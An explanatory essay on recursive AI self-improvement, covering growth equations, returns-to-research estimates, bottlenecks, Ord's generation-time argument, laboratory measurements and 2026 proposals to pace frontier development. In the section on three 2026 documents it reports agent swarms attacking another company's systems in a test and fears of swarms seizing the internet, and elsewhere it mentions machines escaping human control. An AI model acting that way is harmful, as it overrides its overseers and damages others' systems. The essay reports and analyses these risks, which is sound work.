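Recent papers take A to be the computational efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it does with a given amount of computation. Suppose that AI systems do all the research and that C is the computation they run on. Doubling either C or A doubles the number of copies that can work at once, so L = C·A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

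dA/dt = δ·(C·A)^λ·A^(1−β) = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β).

If C stays fixed, this is the growth equation dA/dt = k·A^r again, with r = 1 + λ − β. Each improvement makes the next one harder to find, but it also enlarges the workforce searching for it. The exponent is above 1 if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if λ/β is above 1. Solomonoff and Moravec had already included machine labour in their equations this way, though they were modelling hardware.

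*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the explosive case with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which gives an exponent of 1.39. Swapping the two values gives an exponent below 1 (0.61). In every column of the table, efficiency initially grows at a rate that would double it every 4.5 months if the rate stayed constant.

| | Exponent 1.39 | Exponent 1 | Exponent 0.61 |
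|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 3.9 months | 4.5 months | 5.2 months |
| Tenth doubling | 11 days | 4.5 months | 4.9 years |
| Time to grow 1,024-fold | 15.5 months | 3.75 years | 19 years |
| Afterwards | Infinite at 16.7 months | Same doubling time | Ever longer doubling times |

With the exponent above 1, each doubling takes about three-quarters as long as the one before, and with the exponent below 1, it takes about a third longer. In the second case progress slows but never stops, and a thousandfold gain in 19 years would be impressive but not an explosion.

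A λ of 1.40 is odd because it means that twice as many researchers make 2.6 times as much progress, whereas duplicated effort should keep λ at 1 or below. If λ is 1 and the ratio stays the same, the equation still explodes, since that depends only on the ratio, but it reaches infinity after 23 months instead of 17.

β varies widely across other fields. If λ is 1, the data that Bloom and his co-authors collected put β at about 0.2 for computer chips and about 3 for the American economy as a whole. These values give exponents of 1.8 and −1, and with an exponent of −1 each doubling takes four times as long as the last. Whether AI that does AI research can sustain an explosion depends on where its software falls between them.

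Ord also points out that this is a model of an efficiency explosion rather than an intelligence explosion, since the number of workers grows while their ability stays fixed. He thinks it may still give a lower bound on what could happen, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent whenever that was more productive.

### Estimates of the returns to research

In "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth" (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out conditions under which automation could make growth accelerate or even become infinite. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes their equation for self-improving AI as a contest between diminishing returns and the machine's contribution to its own progress. Aghion and his colleagues also modelled an economy that needs both physical work and thought. If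 machines cannot do or replace the physical work, that work limits output, however capable the machines are at everything else.

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson assumed that AI systems had taken over AI research and that the stock of chips stayed the same. They asked whether better software alone could then keep AI progress accelerating, and concluded that it plausibly could.

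Later papers most often use the estimates of Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who compared past progress with past research effort in three subfields of AI. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that the central values of λ/β were between 1.2 and 1.9. They calculate that if the ratio stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. They warn that this result relies on limited data and a very simplified model.

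The returns to research, λ/β, equal the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) take research effort to be tripling every year and list several estimates of how fast AI algorithms improve, which imply very different returns.

| Estimated gain in efficiency per year | What the estimate covers | Implied λ/β |
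|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Pretraining of small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5 times | Pretraining of the largest models | 0.8 |
| 3 times | Pretraining | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times | All stages of development | 1.1 |
| 10 times | All stages, in a later estimate | 2.1 |

Estimates that cover only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, probably understate the returns because they leave out later stages that researchers also worked on. But the two estimates that cover all stages still differ widely, with ratios of 1.1 and 2.1. At 1.1, the explosive term is barely larger than the drag, so a modest error could reverse the result.

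Quantities other than efficiency can also feed back. Better AI can speed up research on chips as well as on software, and it can earn money that buys more computation. Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek modelled several such loops at once in "When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?" (2026). They calculate a loop's strength by multiplying the elasticities along it. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 per cent. If a 1 per cent rise in AI capability raises revenue by 0.8 per cent, and a 1 per cent rise in revenue eventually buys enough chips to raise capability by 0.5 per cent, the loop has a strength of 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4.

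In the simplified version that Cunningham and colleagues derive, growth accelerates by itself when the strengths of the loops add up to more than 1. A software loop of 0.7 could not sustain acceleration on its own, but with the revenue loop of 0.4 the total is 1.1, which is enough. Because the revenue loop is slower, the acceleration would probably be long rather than sudden.

### Experiments, chips and human tasks

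Jones's equation treats research as something researchers do by thinking. AI systems that do research also need chips to test their ideas, and they may need people for some of the work. The most common objection to the argument is based on these bottlenecks.

If people must still do a tenth of the work on a project, and it takes them as long as before, the project can never run more than ten times as fast, even if machines finish the rest instantly. A similar limit applies to software. Cunningham and colleagues consider a program that needs two algorithms. If each uses half the computation and AI makes one a hundred times more efficient, the total falls by a little less than half, and the other algorithm accounts for almost all of what remains. They expect AI to cause "growth spurts" of this kind, in which one part improves rapidly until improving it further makes little difference.

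A believer in the explosion can reply that the human share need not stay at a tenth, and that the limit will keep rising if machines take over the remaining tasks quickly enough. Davidson and his co-authors found that, in a model, sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an explosion despite such bottlenecks. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they have no data on which research tasks will be hard to automate or how much those tasks will slow the rest.

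Computing power is the possible bottleneck with the most evidence for and against it. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match experts at AI research, one leading developer could run the equivalent of at least several million top researchers, if running each system costs about what it does today. Leading companies employ thousands. But these systems would all share the same chips for their experiments. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used only a tenth of its research computation in 2024 for final training runs, and the rest for experiments and other training that never reached a public product. A laboratory that already uses its chips this way cannot run a thousand times as many experiments just by adding researchers.

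Eth and Davidson answer that better algorithms have reduced the computation needed for experiments and training runs in the past. If a test takes half as much computation, the same chips can run twice as many tests. This works as long as tests on small models remain informative. If experiments must instead grow in proportion to each new generation's training run, they will use up the computation saved, and the limited data available suggest that an explosion through software alone would then be impossible.

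Nobody knows which is the case. Researchers have successfully predicted the performance of large models from very small ones, and more research might improve the predictions. But tests on small models alone would have undervalued the transformer. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used changes in the relative prices of researchers and chips to estimate how easily extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, but their results were inconclusive.

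The supply of human text could also run short. This may matter less in AI research, because an AI agent can change a training program, run it and measure whether it got faster.

### Why Ord doubts the infinity

Some AI research takes time no matter how many researchers and chips a company has. A large training run can last three months or more. But in the growth equation, each improvement immediately helps produce the next. In August 2026, Ord worked out what happens to the equation's infinity if each improvement has to wait for a round of development to finish.

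He begins by counting rounds and ignoring the clock. Let Aₙ be the capability of the AI after n rounds, with

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ),

where f(Aₙ) is the gain that a system of capability Aₙ can produce in one round. Take f(A) = A² and start at 1. The continuous equation with the same right-hand side reaches infinity after one unit of time. In rounds, the capability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This is far faster than exponential growth, but it never reaches infinity, because any number of rounds adds up only finitely many finite gains. The same is true of every other f.

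Reaching infinity by a given date therefore requires completing infinitely many rounds before it. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. If it never falls below some minimum, even a single second, only finitely many rounds fit before any date. Even a generation time that shrinks towards zero may not be enough. If the rounds take 1 year, ½ year, ⅓ year, ¼ year and so on, their total length still grows without limit. But if each round takes half as long as the last, as in Yudkowsky's series of doublings, infinitely many fit into a finite time.

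The gains have a condition of their own, though a much weaker one. They must add up to more than any finite amount. They don't have to grow, and they can even shrink, as long as they don't shrink too fast. Ord's theorem combines the two conditions. Capability becomes infinite at a finite date exactly when

- the generation times add up to a finite total, and
- the gains add up to an infinite one.

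However large the gains from each round, A cannot become infinite in a finite time if the rounds take too long. Ord gives an example in which each round multiplies A by 2^A and the nth round takes 1/n of a year. Starting from 1, A reaches 2, then 8, then 2,048, and after the fourth round, 25 months in, it has 620 digits, but it never becomes infinite. In his other example, the nth round adds only 1/n but takes 1/n^1.01 of a year, so the rounds shorten just fast enough for A to become infinite after about a hundred years. After a million rounds, which take 13 years, A has risen by about 14. People living through these processes would be much more alarmed by the first.

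Li and colleagues found the same obstacle with a different method. They kept the continuous equation but made the AI workforce at any moment depend on how good the software had been a fixed time earlier. With any delay, however short, A no longer becomes infinite in finite time. With a delay of three months and λ/β at 1.386, the number of digits in A doubles about every six months, which is still faster than any exponential. The result does not cover a system that also has some instant feedback.

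Ord thinks there is almost certainly a minimum generation time. Some loops are already fast: an AI system can rewrite the software that surrounds it in seconds. But these loops affect only a small part of what makes a system capable, and would soon run out of improvements. Designing a better pretraining process takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips would take decades. Eth and Davidson had considered AI systems that keep shortening their own training, but did not expect this to continue indefinitely.

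If a round of improvement has a minimum length, and each round then improves the system by a constant percentage, Ord expects an explosion to go through several phases. Progress starts at the exponential rate that human researchers can sustain, then accelerates while automation shortens the rounds. Once the rounds reach their minimum length, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate, and levels off as the system approaches a limit. The growth equation might describe the accelerating phase well but fail when growth becomes exponential again.

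Progress could be fast even if it never became infinite. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times as fast and then never accelerated it further, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human rate.

### What the laboratories have measured

The companies that build the leading systems have published figures on how much of the research AI now does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says its staff wrote everything themselves in 2021, later copied short pieces of code from chatbots, and then gave whole files to coding agents. By Anthropic's count, AI systems wrote over 80 per cent of the code it approved in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. The amount of code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.

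Code is only part of research, and a longer program is not necessarily better. Anthropic therefore also estimated how much of its research and development Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does the work with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the figure depends on the judgement of systems the company was also measuring.

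OpenAI has mostly published figures on how much its researchers use AI. By mid-August 2026, its agents ran for 3.1 working days for every day a human researcher worked, according to a company report that Li and colleagues cite. Willison (2026) describes a chart from the report showing the median researcher's daily spending on agents rising from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 in late August. He guesses that the steep rise at the end came when staff got access to GPT-6 Astra. Earlier in the year, OpenAI said the share of its research computation used for internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

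These figures show that researchers find the agents worth paying for, but they don't measure how much faster the research goes. OpenAI acknowledged that its researchers also gained computing power over the same period and that people still had to steer the work. Chan and colleagues add that GPT-6 fails some of the company's debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

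Surveys are a more direct way to estimate speed. Technical workers told METR that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic reported a roughly fourfold gain among its own staff from Claude Mythos Preview. People find it hard to judge how long a task would have taken without AI, so Cunningham and colleagues trust the upward trend more than the numbers.

METR also tested AI on a research problem that people had long worked on. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 successive improvements had made the training 33 times as fast, and that each 1 per cent gain in speed had taken people roughly 16 hours of work, most of it on ideas that failed. METR gave six AI models a highly optimised version and allowed each to spend up to $10,000. They made only small contributions.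 This is a fair test of whether AI can extend a mature line of research, though it covers one small problem, and the models started after people had found the easier improvements.

The opposite bias is probably more common. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026), Cunningham and Shetty compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only the low branches. At first it fills baskets quickly, and its owner might conclude that people will soon have no work in the orchard. But if the robot can't reach any higher, it contributes nothing once the low branches are bare. A jump in the number of improvements that AI finds could therefore be a one-time gain, unless each new generation of agents can find harder ones.

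### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues tried to turn such evidence into an estimate of the whole loop. They asked whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers, the amount of computation and the other outside inputs stopped growing. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. It requires

returns to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1.

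They set the returns to research at 1, because they took both software efficiency and research effort to be tripling every year. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Judging by past models, doubling software efficiency raises the score by about 4.5 points, which makes the last factor 6.5. The product therefore exceeds 1 if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive.

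Their estimate of the actual gain, from engineers' reports since coding agents came into use, was about 9 per cent a point. Doubling the efficiency of the software would then raise research productivity by roughly half. Since doubling the efficiency again takes about twice the research effort, the loop falls short. Its strength is

1 × 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.6.

If the loop's strength stayed at 0.6, progress would still settle at about 2.4 times the pace that the other inputs could sustain without the loop. METR's later estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before is therefore compatible with feedback that is not yet self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also distinguishes rapid progress from self-sustaining progress, using a number that compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. In its model, progress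 can be rapid while the number is below 1, and the number can pass 1 before anyone sees an acceleration.

The conclusion also depends heavily on the first factor. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the highest estimate, the returns to research are 2.1 and the strength of the loop is about 1.2, so the acceleration would already be self-sustaining. But research effort may be growing much faster than threefold a year now that companies are running so many agents, which would lower the returns. Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation rough and say that AI's effect on research productivity has been rising.

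METR (2026), where two of the paper's co-authors work, called the calibration "very loose" in a note on an earlier version and said it could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues also judge that the gains have not reached the threshold but are probably approaching it. They cite the same calculation, so their agreement adds little evidence.

Even a self-sustaining loop might improve only some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow skills that make AI better at optimising algorithms from the broad skills that most of the economy needs. Companies can train a system on tasks whose results a computer can check, which include making a program run faster but not negotiating a contract. AI could then improve its own software faster and faster while its effect on most other work grew at the ordinary pace, so the feedback would bear out little of the effect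 claim.

Measuring the loop better may not settle when an explosion would come. Li and colleagues replaced the equation's smooth growth with separate ideas that arrive at random, and kept the exponent at 1.39. If every idea improves the software by 1 per cent, 90 per cent of explosions come between 15.5 and 17.9 months after the start. If every idea doubles the software's efficiency, the range is 9.7 to 31.9 months. The 82 steps of the NanoGPT speedrun brought an average improvement of a little over 4 per cent. Steps of that size would make the date fairly predictable, but a few inventions, such as the transformer, brought far larger gains.

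They also calculated how soon an ideal observer could tell an explosion from steady growth with an error rate of 5 per cent. The observer sees every idea as it arrives and knows in advance how strong the acceleration would be. If each idea raises efficiency by 1 per cent, the observer needs 130 of them, which takes about 6.6 months and leaves 10 months of warning. If each idea doubles efficiency, nine are enough, but they take more than 17 months on average to arrive and leave less than two months of warning.

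Outside observers know much less. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the share of research budgets that companies spend on running AI agents, one of the main quantities in the model. They suggest that laboratories randomly assign extra researchers to some teams and extra computation to others, then compare the results. A cheaper method would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computation, or both.

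## How did the link shape the story of an intelligence explosion?

The laboratories that now measure the feedback loop inherited the idea. Citations, mailing-list archives, interviews and court papers record much of how it spread from Good's 1965 paper to the AI companies, and what people added to it along the way.

### From Good to the laboratories

In his 1993 talk, Vinge quoted Good's paragraph about the ultraintelligent machine. He thought Good had understood the runaway but missed its most disturbing consequence, which was that such a machine would not be our tool any more than we are the tools of rabbits. Vinge kept Good's mechanism and added a range of dates based on computer hardware.

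Many of Vinge's early followers met on the mailing list of the Extropians, a movement that hoped to overcome ageing and other human limits through technology. Hanson, Finney, Sandberg, Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom took part in the 1990s. Yudkowsky has said he found the idea at 16 in a book of Vinge's stories. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed MIRI, and soon afterwards he started a second list, SL4. The name stands for "shock level four", the top of his scale of how strange a future someone can discuss calmly. People on these lists argued over whether the explosion would be a "hard takeoff" lasting hours or days or a "soft" one lasting years.

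The institute also brought the idea to people with money. Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis used its 2010 conference to meet the investor Peter Thiel, who then backed their new company, DeepMind. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, read Yudkowsky's essays in 2009. He donated to the institute, invested in DeepMind, and in 2021 led Anthropic's first large funding round.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which quotes Good, reached far more readers. Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter. In two blog posts in early 2015, Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, called it the best thing he had seen on the subject. Dario Amodei and Muehlhauser had read drafts of the posts. Altman and Musk helped found OpenAI that December, and Amodei worked there before co-founding Anthropic. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI and had been critical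 in the decision to start OpenAI.

An email from January 2016, which OpenAI later published, is better evidence than any of these acknowledgements because it gives the idea as a reason for a decision. In it Ilya Sutskever, the research director, told Musk and Altman that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He was responding to an article about hard takeoffs, and he accepted its argument that published research would help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware to start one.

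Grant-makers also took up the idea of an intelligence explosion. Open Philanthropy hired Muehlhauser, who had run MIRI, and gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. It also paid for Cotra's forecast and Roodman's model of world output. Good had never used the long history of economic growth, but studies like Roodman's made it part of the discussion. Good is still cited, for example by Forethought, which begins its account of feedback loops by quoting him.

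This evidence shows that founders and funders knew the idea and that some of them acted on it, but not that AI would have developed very differently otherwise. Google and Facebook built up deep-learning groups after the image-recognition results of 2012, and they had ordinary commercial reasons to do so. For some older ideas in this history, such as Condorcet's feedback between schools and science, the only evidence of a connection is resemblance.

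### What the history of progress added

Good's argument needs no history of technology, but Bostrom's book begins with one. Its first chapter opens with Hanson's growth modes and then reviews the failed forecasts of AI's founders and a set of surveys. Bostrom reaches the mechanism only in the fourth chapter, where he writes

dI/dt = O/R.

I is the system's intelligence, O is the "optimisation power", or skilled effort, applied to improving it, and R is "recalcitrance", the difficulty of improving it further. Suppose the system does nearly all the work itself, so O rises in proportion to I. If R stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If R is inversely proportional to I, growth is hyperbolic, and if R is proportional to I, growth is linear.

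Bostrom wrote in the first chapter that the case for taking machine intelligence seriously need not rest on extrapolating past growth. Past jumps in growth rates are weak evidence that growth rates could jump again, and they make a strange prediction feel like the next item in a series. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) also puts the history first. Its chapter on the explosion follows one called "A century in a decade", which has a section on the last century "compressed". At ten times the historical pace, counting from 1925, the Moon landing of 1969 would have come in 1929.

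Trends in technology also made the date of the explosion something people could argue about. Critics of Good's dates could only offer different guesses, because his dates were guesses too. Vinge's dates depended on hardware and Cotra's on four stated inputs, so critics could dispute those inputs.

The sense of inevitability has two sources. Kurzweil bases it on the smoothness of the curves, which he says continued through two world wars and the Depression. Vinge based it on competition, arguing in 1993 that the advantages of advanced automation were so great that a country banning it would only ensure that somebody else got it first. Altman made a similar argument to Musk in a May 2015 email that came out in a later lawsuit. He thought it almost certain that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, and concluded that someone other than Google should do it first. The language had become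 grander by 2026, when Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quoted Amodei describing the arrival of powerful AI as "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable".

The argument from smooth curves is weak, because Moore's law could have slowed if chip-makers had hired fewer researchers. Competition is a better reason to expect progress to continue, but this expectation is partly self-confirming, because each company has a reason to continue if it expects the others to.

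The story's urgency comes from comparing a fast trend in AI with slow institutions. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares governments to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. In four years, he writes, AI went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Good thought people should prepare before the explosion, but without a trend he could not say how much time they had.

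### When a forecast becomes a target

In "Expectations in Technological Developments" (1998), the sociologists Harro van Lente and Arie Rip described how a shared forecast can help bring about what it predicts. Someone announces a promising possibility, and others put it on their agendas and budget for it. Once enough people plan on it, the promise becomes a requirement, because anyone who ignores it risks falling behind.

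Moore's law is one of their examples. A company designing a chip to sell in two years might expect its rivals to double the number of transistors by then. If they do, a design with a smaller gain will lose. A much larger gain is impractical, since the makers of lenses, materials and printing machines are also preparing for a doubling. Each company's best plan is to meet the forecast, as long as the others do. From the early 1990s the American industry wrote this expectation into shared roadmaps, which set out what chip-makers would need from suppliers and when. A typical step cut the width of a chip's features to 0.7 times its previous value. The area of a transistor then fell to 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 times its previous value, so about twice as many fitted on the same chip.

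Expectations could direct money and engineers, but they could not change what was physically possible. Around 2000, Intel expected its processors to reach 10 gigahertz in about a decade, but within a few years heat stopped them near 4 gigahertz. Transistors kept shrinking because that was still possible.

Timelines for AI could work the same way. An investor who expects general machine intelligence in 2028 has a reason to pay for data centres now, and those data centres would make an early date more likely. *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026) summarises a RAND paper that recommends the United States spend money immediately to preserve its options on an uncertain path to superintelligence. But a timeline is less useful as a target than Moore's law was, because a supplier can't work out from "AGI by 2028" what to build. Projections of training computation are closer to Moore's law in this respect,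 because electricity companies and chipmakers can plan for them.

It is hard to show that a forecast caused any spending. An impressive new model both shortens people's timelines and attracts investment, so the two would move together even if no investor had read a forecast. Board papers that give a timeline as the reason for a purchase would be better evidence. Researchers could also check whether budgets changed after a forecast was revised for a reason unrelated to new models, such as METR's correction of a calculation error in March 2026. They could also compare companies that have similar technical information but different expectations.

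The emails of 2015 and 2016 belong to the first kind, but they are about founding a company and keeping its work secret, not about how much to spend. Outsiders have little other evidence. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. The claim that timelines speed up AI is plausible but so far largely untested.

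A forecast of an intelligence explosion can also make one less likely, because people who expect machines to escape human control may try to prevent it. Moore's law gave chip-makers no such reason to slow down.

### Religion, myth and normal technology

Some scholars think the story owes its appeal to much older stories. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared Moravec and Kurzweil with Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writers. He found that both groups were dissatisfied with the present world and expected an imminent break in history, followed by a perfect world where the saved receive new bodies. For Moravec and Kurzweil, the new bodies are machines running copies of human minds. Geraci also argued that such promises win prestige and money for robotics. The comparison fits Moravec and Kurzweil well but Good less well, since he offered nobody immortality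 and thought the explosion might exterminate us.

Simone Natale and Andrea Ballatore read popular science magazines from the 1950s to the early 1970s for "Imagining the Thinking Machine" (2020). They call AI a technological myth, meaning a shared story, true or not, that gives a technology its significance. The magazines' writers borrowed ideas freely from other fields and treated the failures of existing programs as problems that would soon be solved. Natale and Ballatore argue that controversy strengthened the myth, and that Dreyfus's fierce attacks on the thinking machine helped keep it at the centre of the discussion.

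Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, object to the prediction itself. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they treat inventing new methods, building products and adoption as separate stages, and they expect adoption to take decades. Factories needed about forty years to benefit fully from electric power, because owners first had to rearrange their buildings and retrain their workers. A sudden advance in AI methods would not remove delays like that.

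This argument is strong against a fast version of the effect claim but weaker against the feedback claim, because an AI company that uses its own systems for research does not have to wait for hospitals or factories to change. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that even AI research needs slow experiments, and that a system good at laboratory research may lack the real-world experience it needs elsewhere.

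None of the arguments about religion or myth shows that an intelligence explosion will not happen. Kepler looked for the laws of planetary motion partly because he believed God had arranged the heavens in harmony, and the laws hold regardless of why he looked. An idea's origin does matter when someone cites the number of believers as evidence. Agreement among a thousand people is much weaker evidence if most of them took the idea from the same few books and colleagues than if they each examined the question separately.

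People in the field use the religious comparison against each other too. In January 2026 Amodei warned against "quasi-religious" thinking about AI risk. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the label an ad hominem attack that lowers the status of anyone more worried than Amodei.

### Three documents from 2026

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an early version of which had 1,171 signatures. They gave no date or trend, but wrote that their companies believed they could be close to automating AI research and that nobody could easily predict how much this would accelerate progress. They saw a real risk that capabilities would outrun people's ability to understand or control them. Because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, they asked the US government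 to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development.

Amodei (2026) went much further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. He was also concerned because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the computer systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

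The third document is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* by Chan, Winter and colleagues. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Clark and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They wrote in a personal capacity, according to Stan (2026) in *The window for action may close*. If research became ten times as fast, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. They do not claim that this has started, and Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, reports that they consider an explosion far from certain.

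| | AI speeding up AI | Timing | Main requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July | Automation may be close, with an uncertain effect | None | US support for tools to pace development |
| Amodei, September | Already the main cause of much faster progress | Since about summer 2026 | Outside evaluators inside companies, then coordination among democracies and worldwide |
| Chan and colleagues, September | Could compress years of progress into months or less | Months-long research projects perhaps automated by mid-2028 | Reporting by companies, limits on the pace, emergency plans |

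Amodei made the strongest claim but gave no measurement of the acceleration. METR's November estimate for Anthropic supports his claim for his own company, but it does not show that the same was happening across the industry.

The three documents also share people and data. Amodei signed the July statement, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports. Clark and Pachocki also signed it, then co-wrote the paper, which relies partly on Anthropic's figures. The documents are therefore good evidence of what senior people at these companies believed in 2026, but not three independent findings that AI is speeding itself up.

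AI companies also have a commercial interest in saying that their products may soon set off an intelligence explosion, because the claim implies that the products are extraordinarily powerful. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei's essay appeared, though he was also proposing evaluators and limits that would slow the company down. The commercial motive is a reason to check the figures, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

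On 3 October Hinton wrote that the idea of an explosion through recursive self-improvement was old, but that many leading researchers had only recently begun to think it might happen soon. The journalist 董静 reports the post in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. Hinton's account fits the AI Impacts surveys, in which expected dates moved much more than opinions of the explosion. Good's reasoning had been available for sixty years, but it became urgent in 2026 because people believed the first step was close.

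Amodei still placed AI in "a long line of technological miracles", but his reasons for acting were recent events at AI companies, not the history of technology. Chan and colleagues likewise cite benchmark trends and the share of research that AI systems do. The evidence used to predict a date had moved from the price of computers to the work of AI systems.

### How companies and critics responded

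Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI told CNN it agreed with potentially pacing AI development, and that Anthropic welcomed what it called broad agreement. The headline overstates the request because, as Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories wanted to prepare ways of slowing down and did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Some had doubts even about that, including Danny Sawyer of Google, who thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. After Amodei's essay, Altman said he agreed on the need to pace the frontier, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

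People who agreed on the goal disagreed about how to reach it. Field (2026), in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, reports interviews with 25 people, who were split over whether governments should set "red lines" for AI research, though almost all favoured more transparency. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve their most capable research systems for internal use, which would make an acceleration harder for the public to see. According to Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026), Chan and colleagues worried that badly designed rules could let a government hold back every company except its favourite.

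In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still considered stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, he recommended that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait, which he said it might extend, and postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

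A waiting period lengthens what Ord calls the generation time. If each round of improvement takes three months, mostly for training, a 14-day wait lengthens the round by about 15 per cent, and a wait of 60 to 90 days lengthens it by between two-thirds and 100 per cent. The actual delay could be smaller, because staff and older models can keep working during the wait.

The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thought the company's offer of a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He had already compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. He supposed that six more generations of Claude would follow once full recursive self-improvement took off. On that assumption, Anthropic's waits would total 84 days, while the waits of 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommended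 for everyone would total 12 to 18 months. In September Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His recommendation would provide roughly the lower end of that, and Anthropic's own waits would provide less than three months.
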